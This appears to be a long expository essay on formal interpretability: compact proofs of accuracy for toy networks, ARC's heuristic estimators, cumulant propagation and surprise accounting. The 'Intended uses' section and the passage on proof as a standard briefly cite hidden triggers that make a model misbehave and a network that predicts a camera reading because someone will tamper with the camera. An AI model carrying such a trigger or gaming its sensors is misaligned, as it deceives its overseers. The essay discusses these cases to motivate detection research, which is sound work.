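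Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. Those 100 networks had 358 important frequencies in total, and the actual errors were all below 0.1 for 295 of these frequencies. The median proved limit on the error for those 295 was about 47% of the error from guessing zero. The integration account seems to fit most of the networks, but not all.

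The study bounds the error of one approximation inside one layer, but it doesn't prove a theorem about accuracy. A full proof would also have to cover the x/2 part, the weaker frequencies, the biases, and the route by which information bypasses the MLP layer. It would need a complete description of the network that can be checked in linear time. Yip and colleagues expect this description to be fairly straightforward, but they didn't produce it.

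The study did produce a new finding about the network, unlike the largest-number study. Networks that supposedly use the pizza algorithm have scores that fit the clock formula better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. But if we count only the |x|/2 part, the pizza formula fits better, at 0.99 against 0.85. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weak second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

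−cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(k(a − b)) is −1, so the term raises the score of the right answer exactly where the pizza algorithm fails. Earlier researchers had missed this correction in a network that many considered solved. Finding it took a lot of manual mathematical work, and Yip and colleagues say the approach will need automated tools to be practical.

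### Two rival explanations of group networks

The numbers 0 to 58 form a group under addition modulo 59. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two members into a third, where one member changes nothing and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Wu and colleagues mainly studied S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five items. Combining two members means doing one rearrangement after the other, and the order matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping the first two places and then the second and third gives BCADE, while the opposite order gives CABDE.

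The networks take two permutations, x and y, as input and predict their composition from 120 candidates. There are 14,400 possible input pairs. Each network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, applies a ReLU, and then adds some multiple of the result to each candidate's score.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained such networks in terms of representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For example, each rearrangement of four items corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that rearranges its corners in the same way. Representations that don't split into smaller ones are called irreducible. According to this explanation, the network turns x and y into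 matrices, uses the ReLUs to multiply them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer. The circles in modular addition are a special case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for S5 and came to different conclusions. They explained the networks using cosets, which are equal-sized blocks that divide up a group. In S5, a typical block contains the 24 rearrangements that move the item in one given place to another given place. The two numbers that a neuron looks up cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's block, so the neuron stays at zero. Otherwise the neuron can switch on and raise the scores of candidates outside the block. Every neuron that is on therefore raises the score of the right answer, but only some of them raise the score of any given wrong answer.

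Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these two contradictory explanations to show why the field needs shared criteria. Neither is complete. The representation account doesn't explain how ReLUs could multiply matrices. The coset account is consistent with many choices of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly, and it omits the bias, a fixed amount that the network adds to each candidate's score.

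### An explanation from symmetry

Wu and colleagues found further structure in the weights. S5 has a four-dimensional representation that works like the tetrahedron, but with five evenly spaced points instead of four. Every matrix in it simply moves these five points onto one another. They call such a set of points a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. The network devotes at least one neuron to each ordered pair of points, so this part of the calculation needs at least 25 neurons. Together they compute:

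score(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

The sum runs over all pairs of points b and b′, and a is a direction that all the neurons share. The expression x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the rearrangement by which the candidate z differs from the right answer. If z is correct, this rearrangement leaves everything in place.

For five evenly spaced points, the formula reduces to a simple rule based on each point's height in the direction a. Applying x⁻¹zy⁻¹ rearranges the points, and the candidate's score falls in proportion to the total height gained by the points that move upwards. For example, if the heights are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the rearrangement swaps the points at heights 2 and −1, one of them rises by 3, so the candidate loses 3 units. The right answer loses nothing because it leaves every point in place. Any other candidate moves at least one point upwards, so with these heights it loses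 at least 1 unit.

The score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, a property Wu and colleagues call bi-equivariance, so the right answer's lead is the same for all 14,400 inputs. Trained networks have this property approximately, although their architecture doesn't require it.

The new explanation also shows how the earlier ones fit together. The numbers that a single neuron looks up for x or y have the ρ-set form exactly when they satisfy both the representation description and the coset description. So both teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine. The new explanation also accounts for why networks in the first study learned one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another. The common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. I take this as good evidence for the explanation, since it doesn't depend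 on any proof.

### Turning the explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues used the same four steps for each proof:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Find a lower limit on the idealised network's margin, which is the right answer's lead over the best wrong one.
3. Find an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
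4. Count an input as correct only if the margin is larger than the difference.

As in the largest-number study, a false explanation can lower the bound but can't make it wrong. With the symmetry explanation, step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network, because the margin is the same for every input. With the coset explanation, the team averaged each neuron's weights over its blocks and assumed the worst about everything the explanation leaves open. The ignored bias would have weakened this proof, so they also trained networks without a bias. They gave no separate proof for the representation explanation.

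They tested the proofs on 100 networks trained on S5:

| Proof | Average accuracy bound | Average time | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s | m × n³ |
| Symmetry explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 s | m × n² |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not given | m × n² |

Here m is the number of neurons and n is the size of the group. The symmetry proof is about three times faster than brute force, a modest gain given that the formulas differ by a factor of n (120 for S5), but the advantage should grow for larger groups. These times exclude the search for each neuron's label. Wu and colleagues automated that search, but one step was fragile, so they ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.

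Although the bound averaged 50.4%, it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and 0% for about half. The team inspected the failures and found that 45 networks departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the neurons didn't share a single direction a. In others, neurons were missing for some pairs of points, and the team suspect that these networks approximate the sum as Yip and colleagues describe. The remaining 55 networks had an average bound of 91.7%.

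The bounds fail on networks that depart from the explanation partly because the proof checks that the direction is shared. But the networks without a shared direction also tend to have a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that they learned a worse solution. The explanation does less well on other groups, failing to fit 48% of the networks trained on S4 (the rearrangements of four items) and 78% of those trained on A5 (which contains half of the members of S5). The team also could not get meaningful bounds on the loss, even for S5.

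### Does a failed bound refute an explanation?

Wu and colleagues treat a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against one, because there is no formal rule for translating an informal explanation into a proof. Their proof for the coset explanation may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The same team proposed the explanation that did better and wrote the proofs for both, so a supporter of the coset explanation might have found a better proof for it.

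Every network the team examined has the coset pattern, yet the accuracy bound based on that pattern was 0% each time. A true but incomplete description got the same score as no description at all. Accuracy bounds can therefore be used to identify a nearly complete explanation, but not to tell which of two partial explanations is closer.

In small networks, comparing the actual error with the proved limit often shows whether the explanation or the method of bounding its error is at fault. In the modular addition study, the actual error was 3% to 5% and the proved limit was 48% to 70%, so the explanation was good and the bounding method was poor. If the idealised network's actual scores were far from the real network's, the explanation would be at fault. This check uses brute force, so it isn't available for the large networks where the standard would matter most.

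Even so, the proofs distinguished explanations better than the existing experiments did. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account by altering the network and measuring its performance. For example, flipping the sign of the weights for one input cut accuracy to 0%, while flipping it for both inputs left accuracy at 100%. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no subgroups that could supply useful blocks, so the coset account can't apply. The two sign flips still gave accuracies of 0% and 99.7%, so the tests would have supported the coset account whether or not it was true.

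Ayonrinde and Jaburi later judged compact proofs promising because the approach covers many of the qualities that make an explanation good. Jaburi also co-wrote the group study, so this judgment isn't independent.

### Proofs from learned features

People had to design each of these proofs for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), another paper with Gross as a corresponding author, identifies this as the main obstacle to extending the proofs to larger models and outlines a general recipe. The recipe starts from a crosscoder, a separate model trained to represent a network's activations at many layers as combinations of a few shared features. If a procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof, nobody would have to write a new proof for each network.

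The recipe works through the network one layer at a time. Let ε be a limit on the distance between the network's real activations and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. Then

ε at this layer ≤ K × (ε at the previous layer) + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K were 3 at every layer, an initial error of 0.1 would grow to 8.1 after four layers, even without any new error. New error arises partly because features interact. The recipe treats each neuron as if one dominant feature determined its input, and it has to allow for the effect of all the others.

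The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. On average, the dominant feature made up only 30% of a neuron's input, measured by absolute size. They report non-vacuous bounds for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. They hadn't expected one for the whole model, because a crosscoder doesn't explain how features produce one another.

The researchers found the error term itself more useful. When they added a penalty for interactions to the crosscoder's training, the dominant feature's share rose to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the features easier to reason about, but the proof still has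 no formula for interactions in the attention and normalisation layers. They expect that reducing the error enough for a useful bound will generally require longer proofs.

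## Replacing proof with a presumption of independence

ARC funded the study of the largest-number network, but it doesn't expect proofs to work for large networks, because a proof has to cover the worst case for every interaction between the parts of a network, even ones irrelevant to the behaviour in question. The same requirement loosened the bounds in that study.

ARC gives the example of an image-recognition network where a neuron that detects curves feeds a second curve detector in a later layer. The weights between the two suggest that the later neuron responds when the earlier one does. Proving this would require showing that no other neuron cancels the signal on the way. Interpretability researchers instead assume that there is no such neuron unless someone finds one.

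In general, it's hard to prove a lack of structure. About a tenth of the digits of π appear to be zeros, presumably because nothing favours one digit over another, but nobody has proved it. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input until the output looks random, pose a similar problem. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether any 256-bit input makes the hash function SHA-256 output 256 zeros. If every output is effectively random, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing 256 zeros, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. This estimate takes only a few lines to work out, but a proof either way seems out of reach.

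ARC therefore proposes to assume a lack of structure by default, and to revise the estimate whenever someone points out a pattern.

A defender of proof can reply that a revisable estimate guarantees nothing. An estimated accuracy of 99% could be wrong because of a pattern that nobody noticed, whereas a proved accuracy of 70% holds whatever the researchers overlooked. This objection is serious for safety work, where the main worry is often such a pattern, like a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. ARC accepts that its conclusions stay open to revision and hopes to make them robust by searching thoroughly for structure, but it has only tentative ideas about how to formalize this. Its stronger answer is that a large network may have no short proof of the property that matters, or none that anyone can find, in which case an estimate is the only formal result available.

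### Twin primes and Fermat's last theorem

Number theorists have long reasoned in this way. A twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many pairs but can't prove it. Among the numbers up to a large N, about one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are unrelated, the chance of both is

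1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln² N

so there should be about N/ln² N pairs up to N. That number grows without limit, and the estimated probability that there are infinitely many pairs is 1.

Whether x is prime affects the chance that x + 2 is prime. A prime x above 3 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, but x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance, because x can't be a multiple of 3. This multiplies the estimate by 3/4, for a combined factor of 1.5. Correcting for 5, 7 and later primes in the same way lowers the factor to about 1.32. Experimental data seem to agree with that figure, though a proof would be extremely difficult.

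The first step of this argument would also give a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The calculation treats the primality of each number as independent, so the probability accounts for chance but not for unnoticed relationships between the numbers.

The presumption of independence fails less obviously in the cubic case of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is more than 2. If sums of two nth powers are presumed unrelated to nth powers, the chance of a solution is 2.8% for n = 4 and about 0.15% for all higher values of n together. For cubes, however, the expected number of solutions grows very slowly without limit, so the estimated chance of a solution is 100%. There should be about three solutions among the numbers up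 to a million, but there are none. Under the presumption, the probability of finding none in that range is about 5%.

The reason is an identity that turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. More careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The estimated probability that a solution exists falls from 100% to 0. Christiano and colleagues consider such a dramatic reversal unusual. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the simple estimate predicts infinitely many, thinly spread. Solutions do exist, as the estimate predicted, and a mathematician found the first in 1988.

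Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and guess that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the problems. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without formal rules they have no check on their own bias.

### The heuristic estimator

A heuristic estimator would work like a proof checker, which takes a statement and a purported proof and reports whether the proof is valid. The estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a number, G(Y | Π), its best guess at Y given those arguments. It returns a guess even when Π is empty. It accepts several arguments at once because any argument may need another to correct it. It doesn't look for arguments itself, so its estimate can only be as good as the arguments it is given.

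Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants:** G(c | Π) = c for any fixed number c.
- **Linearity:** G(aX + bY | Π) = a × G(X | Π) + b × G(Y | Π).
- **Respect for proofs:** a proof that X ≥ 0 can serve as the basis for an argument π such that G(X | Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π.
- **Irrelevant arguments:** G(X | Π, π) = G(X | Π) if π has no bearing on X.
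- **Repetition and order:** repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence:** G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) × G(Y | Π) if Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related.

The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are still informal because nobody has precisely defined "no bearing" or "no reason". In 2022 the team knew of no estimator with all six properties.

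Linearity fails for a simple estimator whose arguments are proved upper and lower limits and which returns the midpoint between the best two. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else provable about them. The estimate for AB is 1/2, although independence would suggest 1/4. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. Exactly one of the four products equals 1, so they add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2.

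Random sampling also fits the general definition of a heuristic estimator, but Christiano and colleagues want a deductive estimator, which works forward from the definition of the program. Sampling works equally well on a program that someone has deliberately made impossible to understand, so a good result doesn't show why the program behaves as it does. The team admits that it can't formally define the distinction between sampling and deductive estimation.

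### Correcting products with cumulants

For any two quantities,

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where E is the average and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two rise and fall together. The presumption of independence sets the covariance to zero until someone points out its value. Suppose two switches are each on half the time. The default guess is that both are on a quarter of the time. If someone then shows that they always move together, the covariance is 1/4 and the estimate rises to 1/2.

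Christiano and colleagues apply this rule to arithmetic circuits, which are calculations built from additions and multiplications. The inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the task is to estimate the average output. One of their examples multiplies z₁ + z₂ by 1 + z₂:

1. The two sums have means 0 and 1.
2. If they are unrelated, their product has mean 0 × 1 = 0.
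3. Both sums contain z₂, which has variance 1, so their covariance is 1.
4. The corrected estimate is 0 + 1 = 1, which is exactly right.

Some relationships involve three or more quantities at once. Score two coin tosses as +1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let a third number be the product of the two scores. Any two of these three numbers are unrelated, but all three multiplied together always make 1. Cumulants measure such relationships. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the second cumulant of a pair is their covariance, and the third cumulant, for three quantities, is

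κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

This is the part of the average of XYZ that the means and covariances don't account for. In the coin example it is 1. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern with more quantities.

Cumulant propagation goes through a circuit one step at a time. It calculates the cumulants of each new value from those of the earlier values, and sets any cumulant it isn't tracking to zero. For an addition, the cumulants simply add up. A multiplication brings in higher cumulants:

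Cov(XY, Z) = κ(X, Y, Z) + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

A circuit that multiplies z₁ by z₂, then by z₁ again, and then by z₂ again outputs z₁²z₂², whose average is 1. Using only means and covariances, we would estimate this average as 0, because z₁z₂ has no covariance with either input. But the third cumulant of z₁z₂, z₁ and z₂ is 1. Tracking it gives z₁²z₂ a covariance of 1 with z₂, so the estimate for the output becomes 0 + 1 = 1.

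Tracking every covariance takes time proportional to the square of the number of steps, and tracking higher cumulants takes much longer. In this system an argument is therefore a list of the cumulants worth tracking, and combining several arguments means merging their lists. The purpose of an explanation is then to identify the few relationships that matter in a large calculation. The team say that tracking more cumulants improves the estimates in practice, although they report no experiments.

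### Negative estimates for squares

Cumulant propagation has all the desired properties except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If nobody has listed the covariance of X and Z, the method sets it to zero, and then

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

The average of a square can't be negative. The mistake is to treat X and Z as unrelated when both are strongly correlated with Y. A better default for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42.

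That repair works for covariances but requires more computation. Higher cumulants have the same problem, and Christiano and colleagues know of no repair for them that avoids an exponential slowdown. They also reject replacing negative estimates with zero, because this discards the information behind the estimate, puts the answer at the very edge of what is possible, and in its simple form violates linearity. They judged the estimator inadequate for these reasons, although ARC later returned to cumulant propagation for wide networks with random weights.

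### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. The idea comes from ordinary probability, where someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now.

In the main example, Y is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102, ..., √120. Before any calculation, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9. Each argument then reveals one digit.

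| Digits revealed | Estimate of the sum |
|---|---|
| None | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
| √101 (a 5) | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 (a 5 and a 4) | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| All twenty | 78 |

Each argument changes only its own term. Even after a run of low digits, the guess for each of the other digits stays at 4.5, because a deductive estimator doesn't generalize from examples.

The first formal version of the requirement is called iterated estimation. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

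G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

Once the first digit is known, the estimate is 90.5. The best guess at the estimate after the second digit should then also be 90.5. It drops to 90, but no one could have predicted that from the first argument.

A more demanding version, error orthogonality, also brings in estimates of some other quantity X. For any Π₁ and Π₂ that are part of Π,

G( (Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂ ) = 0

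The error in the estimate of Y should have no predictable relationship with the estimate of X. If the estimate of Y tended to be too low whenever the estimate of X was high, we could improve the estimate of Y by adding a multiple of the estimate of X.

Both conditions are hard to use because they require the estimator to estimate its own output. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognizing questions of this form and returning the required answer, without being any better at estimation. Since even the simplest test includes the estimator's own code, the conditions don't help much in designing that code.

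Christiano and colleagues therefore tried an objective version, which they call accuracy. It requires an estimate's error to average zero over a distribution of similar problems and to be uncorrelated with given predictors, such as the estimates from the separate arguments. Linear regression can combine arguments in this way, but it has two difficulties.

The first is computation. The team considered the average product of many correlated bell-curve variables, which is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. Each argument adds up some of these pairings. Combining two arguments by regression requires counting the pairings they share. The team proved that this is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which nobody expects a fast method. Estimating the count by sampling works unless the arguments overlap too much.

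The second is that accuracy can clash with respect for proofs. The permanent of a square grid of numbers is the result of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. Three quick estimates use the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. Regression merges them accurately, but for a 3 by 3 grid with a single 1 and eight zeros, the merged estimate is negative, and a grid without negative entries can't have a negative permanent. There is a more natural way to merge them:

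row estimate × column estimate ÷ grand-total estimate

This is never negative for such grids, but it doesn't satisfy the accuracy condition. Accuracy also depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution, and the team concluded that it can't adequately replace the original conditions.

By October 2024, Christiano and colleagues still had no satisfactory formal version of unpredictable errors, and no estimator with all the properties on the 2022 list. Eric Neyman, who worked on both papers, had found an algorithm for logic circuits that combines linearity with respect for proofs. But uninformative arguments change its estimates, so it fails the condition on irrelevant arguments. The group suspects that another, undiscovered property would rule out such unnatural solutions.

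None of these conditions prevents cherry-picking. In the square-root example, nine of the twenty digits are 5 or more, and they add up to 60. Revealing only those nine changes the estimate from 90 to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5, much further from the true sum of 78, although every argument is a valid proof about a digit. An estimate depends partly on how someone chose the arguments, and the estimator has no information about that choice. This strengthens the case for proof as a standard, since a proved bound stays valid regardless of who supplies the proof or why.

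### Intended uses

The team wants such an estimator mainly to detect dangers that ordinary testing misses. Christiano and colleagues describe mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for inputs where a network's output seems fine but has an unusual cause. For example, a network might predict that a camera will show a smiling person because somebody will be smiling in the room, or because somebody will tamper with the camera. An explanation of the normal case might not cover the tampering. The other use is estimating the probability of rare failures, including failures on kinds of input that testers can't easily sample. Christiano, Neyman and Xu hoped developers could eventually use such estimates during training to make these failures less likely, as well as to measure the risk afterwards.

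## Counting surprise in bits: a Boolean circuit and the largest-number model

A heuristic estimator turns an explanation into an estimate, but it doesn't measure how good the explanation is. In June 2024, ARC proposed surprise accounting as a way to measure this. The proposal, written by Jacob Hilton, adds the surprise of the explanation itself to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given that explanation.

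Surprise has a precise meaning in information theory. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit, ten heads in a row carry 10 bits, and a certain event carries none. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation increases with each coincidence it relies on, meaning each fact about the network that could have been otherwise. Steps that would work for any network add nothing, and neither do facts that follow from earlier ones. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who knows the explanation. An explanation is better when the sum of the two surprises is lower.

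The two terms play the same roles as proof length and bound tightness, but because both are in bits, we can add them and use the total to rank any two explanations. ARC compares this total to the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. The criterion adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter to a measure of how badly the model fits. An automated search can also minimize the total, and ARC hopes to search for explanations this way while the network is still training.

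### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a value. The top half combines the inputs in pairs, using four gates, then two, then one. The bottom half does the same with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two results. Any wire into a gate may have a NOT on it. The gates look randomly arranged, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

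| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Chance of TRUE on each input | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 0.78125 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

**With no explanation**, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so each of the 256 outputs carries 1 bit of surprise. A brute-force proof would have to check the same 256 cases.

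The final gate could have been an AND, so noting that it is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four. The surprise is then log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits for each TRUE, or 106.25 bits for all 256 outputs.

Each wire in the top half of the circuit has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, either both wires have one or neither does. Each of these 15 coincidences adds 1 bit of surprise, on top of the bit for the final gate.

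The two halves therefore start with opposite values, a correlation of −1. Suppose two corresponding gates receive opposite inputs. If one is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are always opposite. If both are the same kind, their outputs differ only half the time. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the gates, so both cases are equally likely and the correlation halves to −0.5. It halves again at each of the next two layers and reaches the final gate as −0.125. This raises the chance of TRUE to

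0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125

and each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 0.356 bits. The pattern costs 15 bits and saves 15.08, so it's barely worth including.

**The pattern of AND and OR gates.** Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. That adds seven more coincidences. By De Morgan's law, "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half is the negation of the top half, and the correlation now stays at −1 all the way through the two halves. One half is always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

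The NOT pattern helps little by itself because the randomly chosen gates remove most of the correlation before it reaches the end. The gate pattern would help even less by itself, because with random NOTs the two halves are unrelated. It would use 7 bits and save none, leaving a total of 114.25. Together the two patterns use 22 bits and save 106. A search that adds one pattern at a time and keeps only those that lower the total could easily miss the explanation.

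Surprise accounting gives credit to some partial explanations. A proof that used only the fact that the final gate is an OR would give a lower bound of 0% on how often the output is TRUE, because both halves might always be FALSE. Under surprise accounting, the same fact reduces the total from 256 bits to 107. The coset explanation of group networks was true but incomplete, and it got a bound of 0%. It might have done better on this kind of scale, although nobody has done the count.

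The best explanation of this circuit amounts to a proof, but ARC doesn't expect the same of circuits in general, such as one that computes a cryptographic hash function.

### When an explanation is complete

Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it to make the bottom half, and joining the two halves with an OR gate. This fixed 7 gates and 14 possible NOTs in the bottom half, the type of the final gate, and the match between the two wires leading into it. These are 23 two-way choices, so a random circuit of this shape would have the pattern about once in 8.4 million tries. The explanation has 23 bits of surprise, one for each of these choices, and there is no reason to expect an explanation with less surprise unless the random choices happened to form a pattern of their own.

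ARC's *AlgZoo*, a later post about a collection of tiny trained networks, turns this comparison into a definition. Someone fully understands a model if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model. Training picks one setting of the weights out of a vast number, which makes some coincidences likely. If the total surprise exceeds the bits of optimization, the explanation still relies on luck or leaves out some structure that training produced.

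This gives interpretability a stopping rule, which ablation scores don't provide. But applying it requires knowing how much optimization went into the network, which is hard to measure for a trained network because it isn't built by making 23 known choices. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit, but it may be very loose if the network would behave the same with slightly different weights. ARC says only that its total for a ten-weight recurrent network, about 40 bits, "plausibly matches" the optimization.

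The definition also allows a lookup table to explain a network that memorizes unrelated facts. Suppose a network has memorized the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A table of its answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves no surprise. That total is no better than the total with no explanation, but training also had to select for 1,000 separate coincidences, so the table is a full explanation. Suppose instead that all the questions ask whether a number is even, and that the network looks at the last digit. If describing that mechanism takes 50 bits, the table is 950 bits too long. ARC generally considers a lookup table good enough if no other explanation has a lower total.

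Many cases will fall between these two. ARC gives the example of a weight that reflects the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. That value follows from the rules of the game, but perhaps not by any short argument. The weight may have no explanation except that it fits the average of many games. ARC lists such regularities among the problems that a good theory of heuristic explanations still has to handle.

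### An estimate for the largest-number network

Gabriel Wu (not the Wu of the group-network study) tried these ideas on a trained network while visiting ARC, writing a heuristic explanation of the transformer that finds the largest number. The version of the transformer in Wu (2024), *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64, so there are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ possible inputs. Wu estimates the transformer's soft accuracy, which is the average probability it gives the right answer.

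The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof. Both multiply out the same attention, copying and direct tables, and go through every combination of largest and last number. For the other numbers in the sequence, the proof checks each value separately and assumes the worst order, while Wu estimates the range of effects these numbers typically have.

For this Wu uses bin propagation, which divides a distribution into ten equally likely bins and stores the average of each. To combine two quantities, it presumes that they are independent, computes the result for all 100 pairs of bins, sorts the results and groups them into ten new bins. With two bins instead of ten, adding a quantity stored as 1 and 3 to one stored as 0 and 10 gives 1, 3, 11 and 13, which become 2 and 12. The estimate then takes five steps:

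1. Fix the largest number and the last number, and read from the tables how much attention score the largest number gets and how much a random other number gets. This is exact apart from the binning.
2. Convert the scores into shares of attention, presuming that the ten scores are independent. Average over the possible last numbers.
3. Estimate the output score of each of the 64 candidate answers. It is the sum of what the largest number adds, what the other nine add, what the direct route adds, and a constant for the last position. Presume that all of these are independent, and that the attention a number gets is independent of what it adds.
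4. Convert the 64 scores into probabilities, again presuming independence, and take the average probability of the right answer.
5. Repeat for every possible largest number, and weight the results by how often each one occurs.

None of these assumptions is quite true. The ten numbers must all be different, for instance, and a number's size affects both how much attention it gets and which answers it supports. Wu ignores these relationships.

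The calculation takes about 3 seconds on Wu's computer. Its cost grows as n³ + n² log k × b² log b, where n is the number of possible tokens, k the length of the input and b the number of bins. The n³ part is only for multiplying out the tables. The result is much closer to the truth than the bounds that Gross and colleagues proved for networks of the same size:

| Method | Result | True value |
|---|---|---|
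| Wu's estimate | 0.99992 | 0.99990 |
| Cubic proof | at least 0.914 | 0.9988 |
| Sub-cubic proof | at least 0.674 | 0.9988 |

The comparison is only rough, because the proofs concern ordinary accuracy, allow repeated numbers and are averaged over many networks, while Wu's figures are for soft accuracy on a single network. It's also easy to estimate the accuracy of a nearly perfect network closely, since guessing an accuracy of 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. The estimated error rate is 0.00008 and the true rate is 0.00010, so the estimate is about 20% too low.

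Wu therefore also ran a harder test, adding random noise to every weight to make 100 damaged copies with lower accuracy. The estimates for these copies were on average 2.5 percentage points too high. Using more bins consistently lowers the estimate, so the coarse bins may account for part of the error. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" and didn't worry about cherry-picking, because the method has few adjustable settings and the results did not influence changes to it. The test is decent evidence that presuming independence works on this network, though it is only a one-layer toy.

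The largest-number example is less informative about surprise accounting because Wu never counted the bits. The limit would be about 8,500 bits, roughly the number of parameters, or less if the network's behaviour doesn't depend on their exact values. Wu strongly suspects that the explanation exceeds this limit, so an estimate can be very accurate without amounting to a full understanding. A possible remedy is to replace some of the detailed calculations with a simple guess at the result and add bits for how far the guess is from the truth, but Wu wasn't sure that any remedy would work. Wu also had no version of the method for a single input, which experiments on detecting anomalies would need.

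### Objections and replies

A commenter on Hilton's post said that the method sounds like minimum description length, an established principle for choosing a model of some data. It favors the model that minimizes the total length of the model's description and the description of the data given the model. Hilton agreed that the basic idea is the same but said that the two solve different problems. Given the 256 inputs and their outputs, minimum description length would replace the circuit with a simpler one that always outputs TRUE, whereas surprise accounting has to explain why the original circuit behaves as it does.

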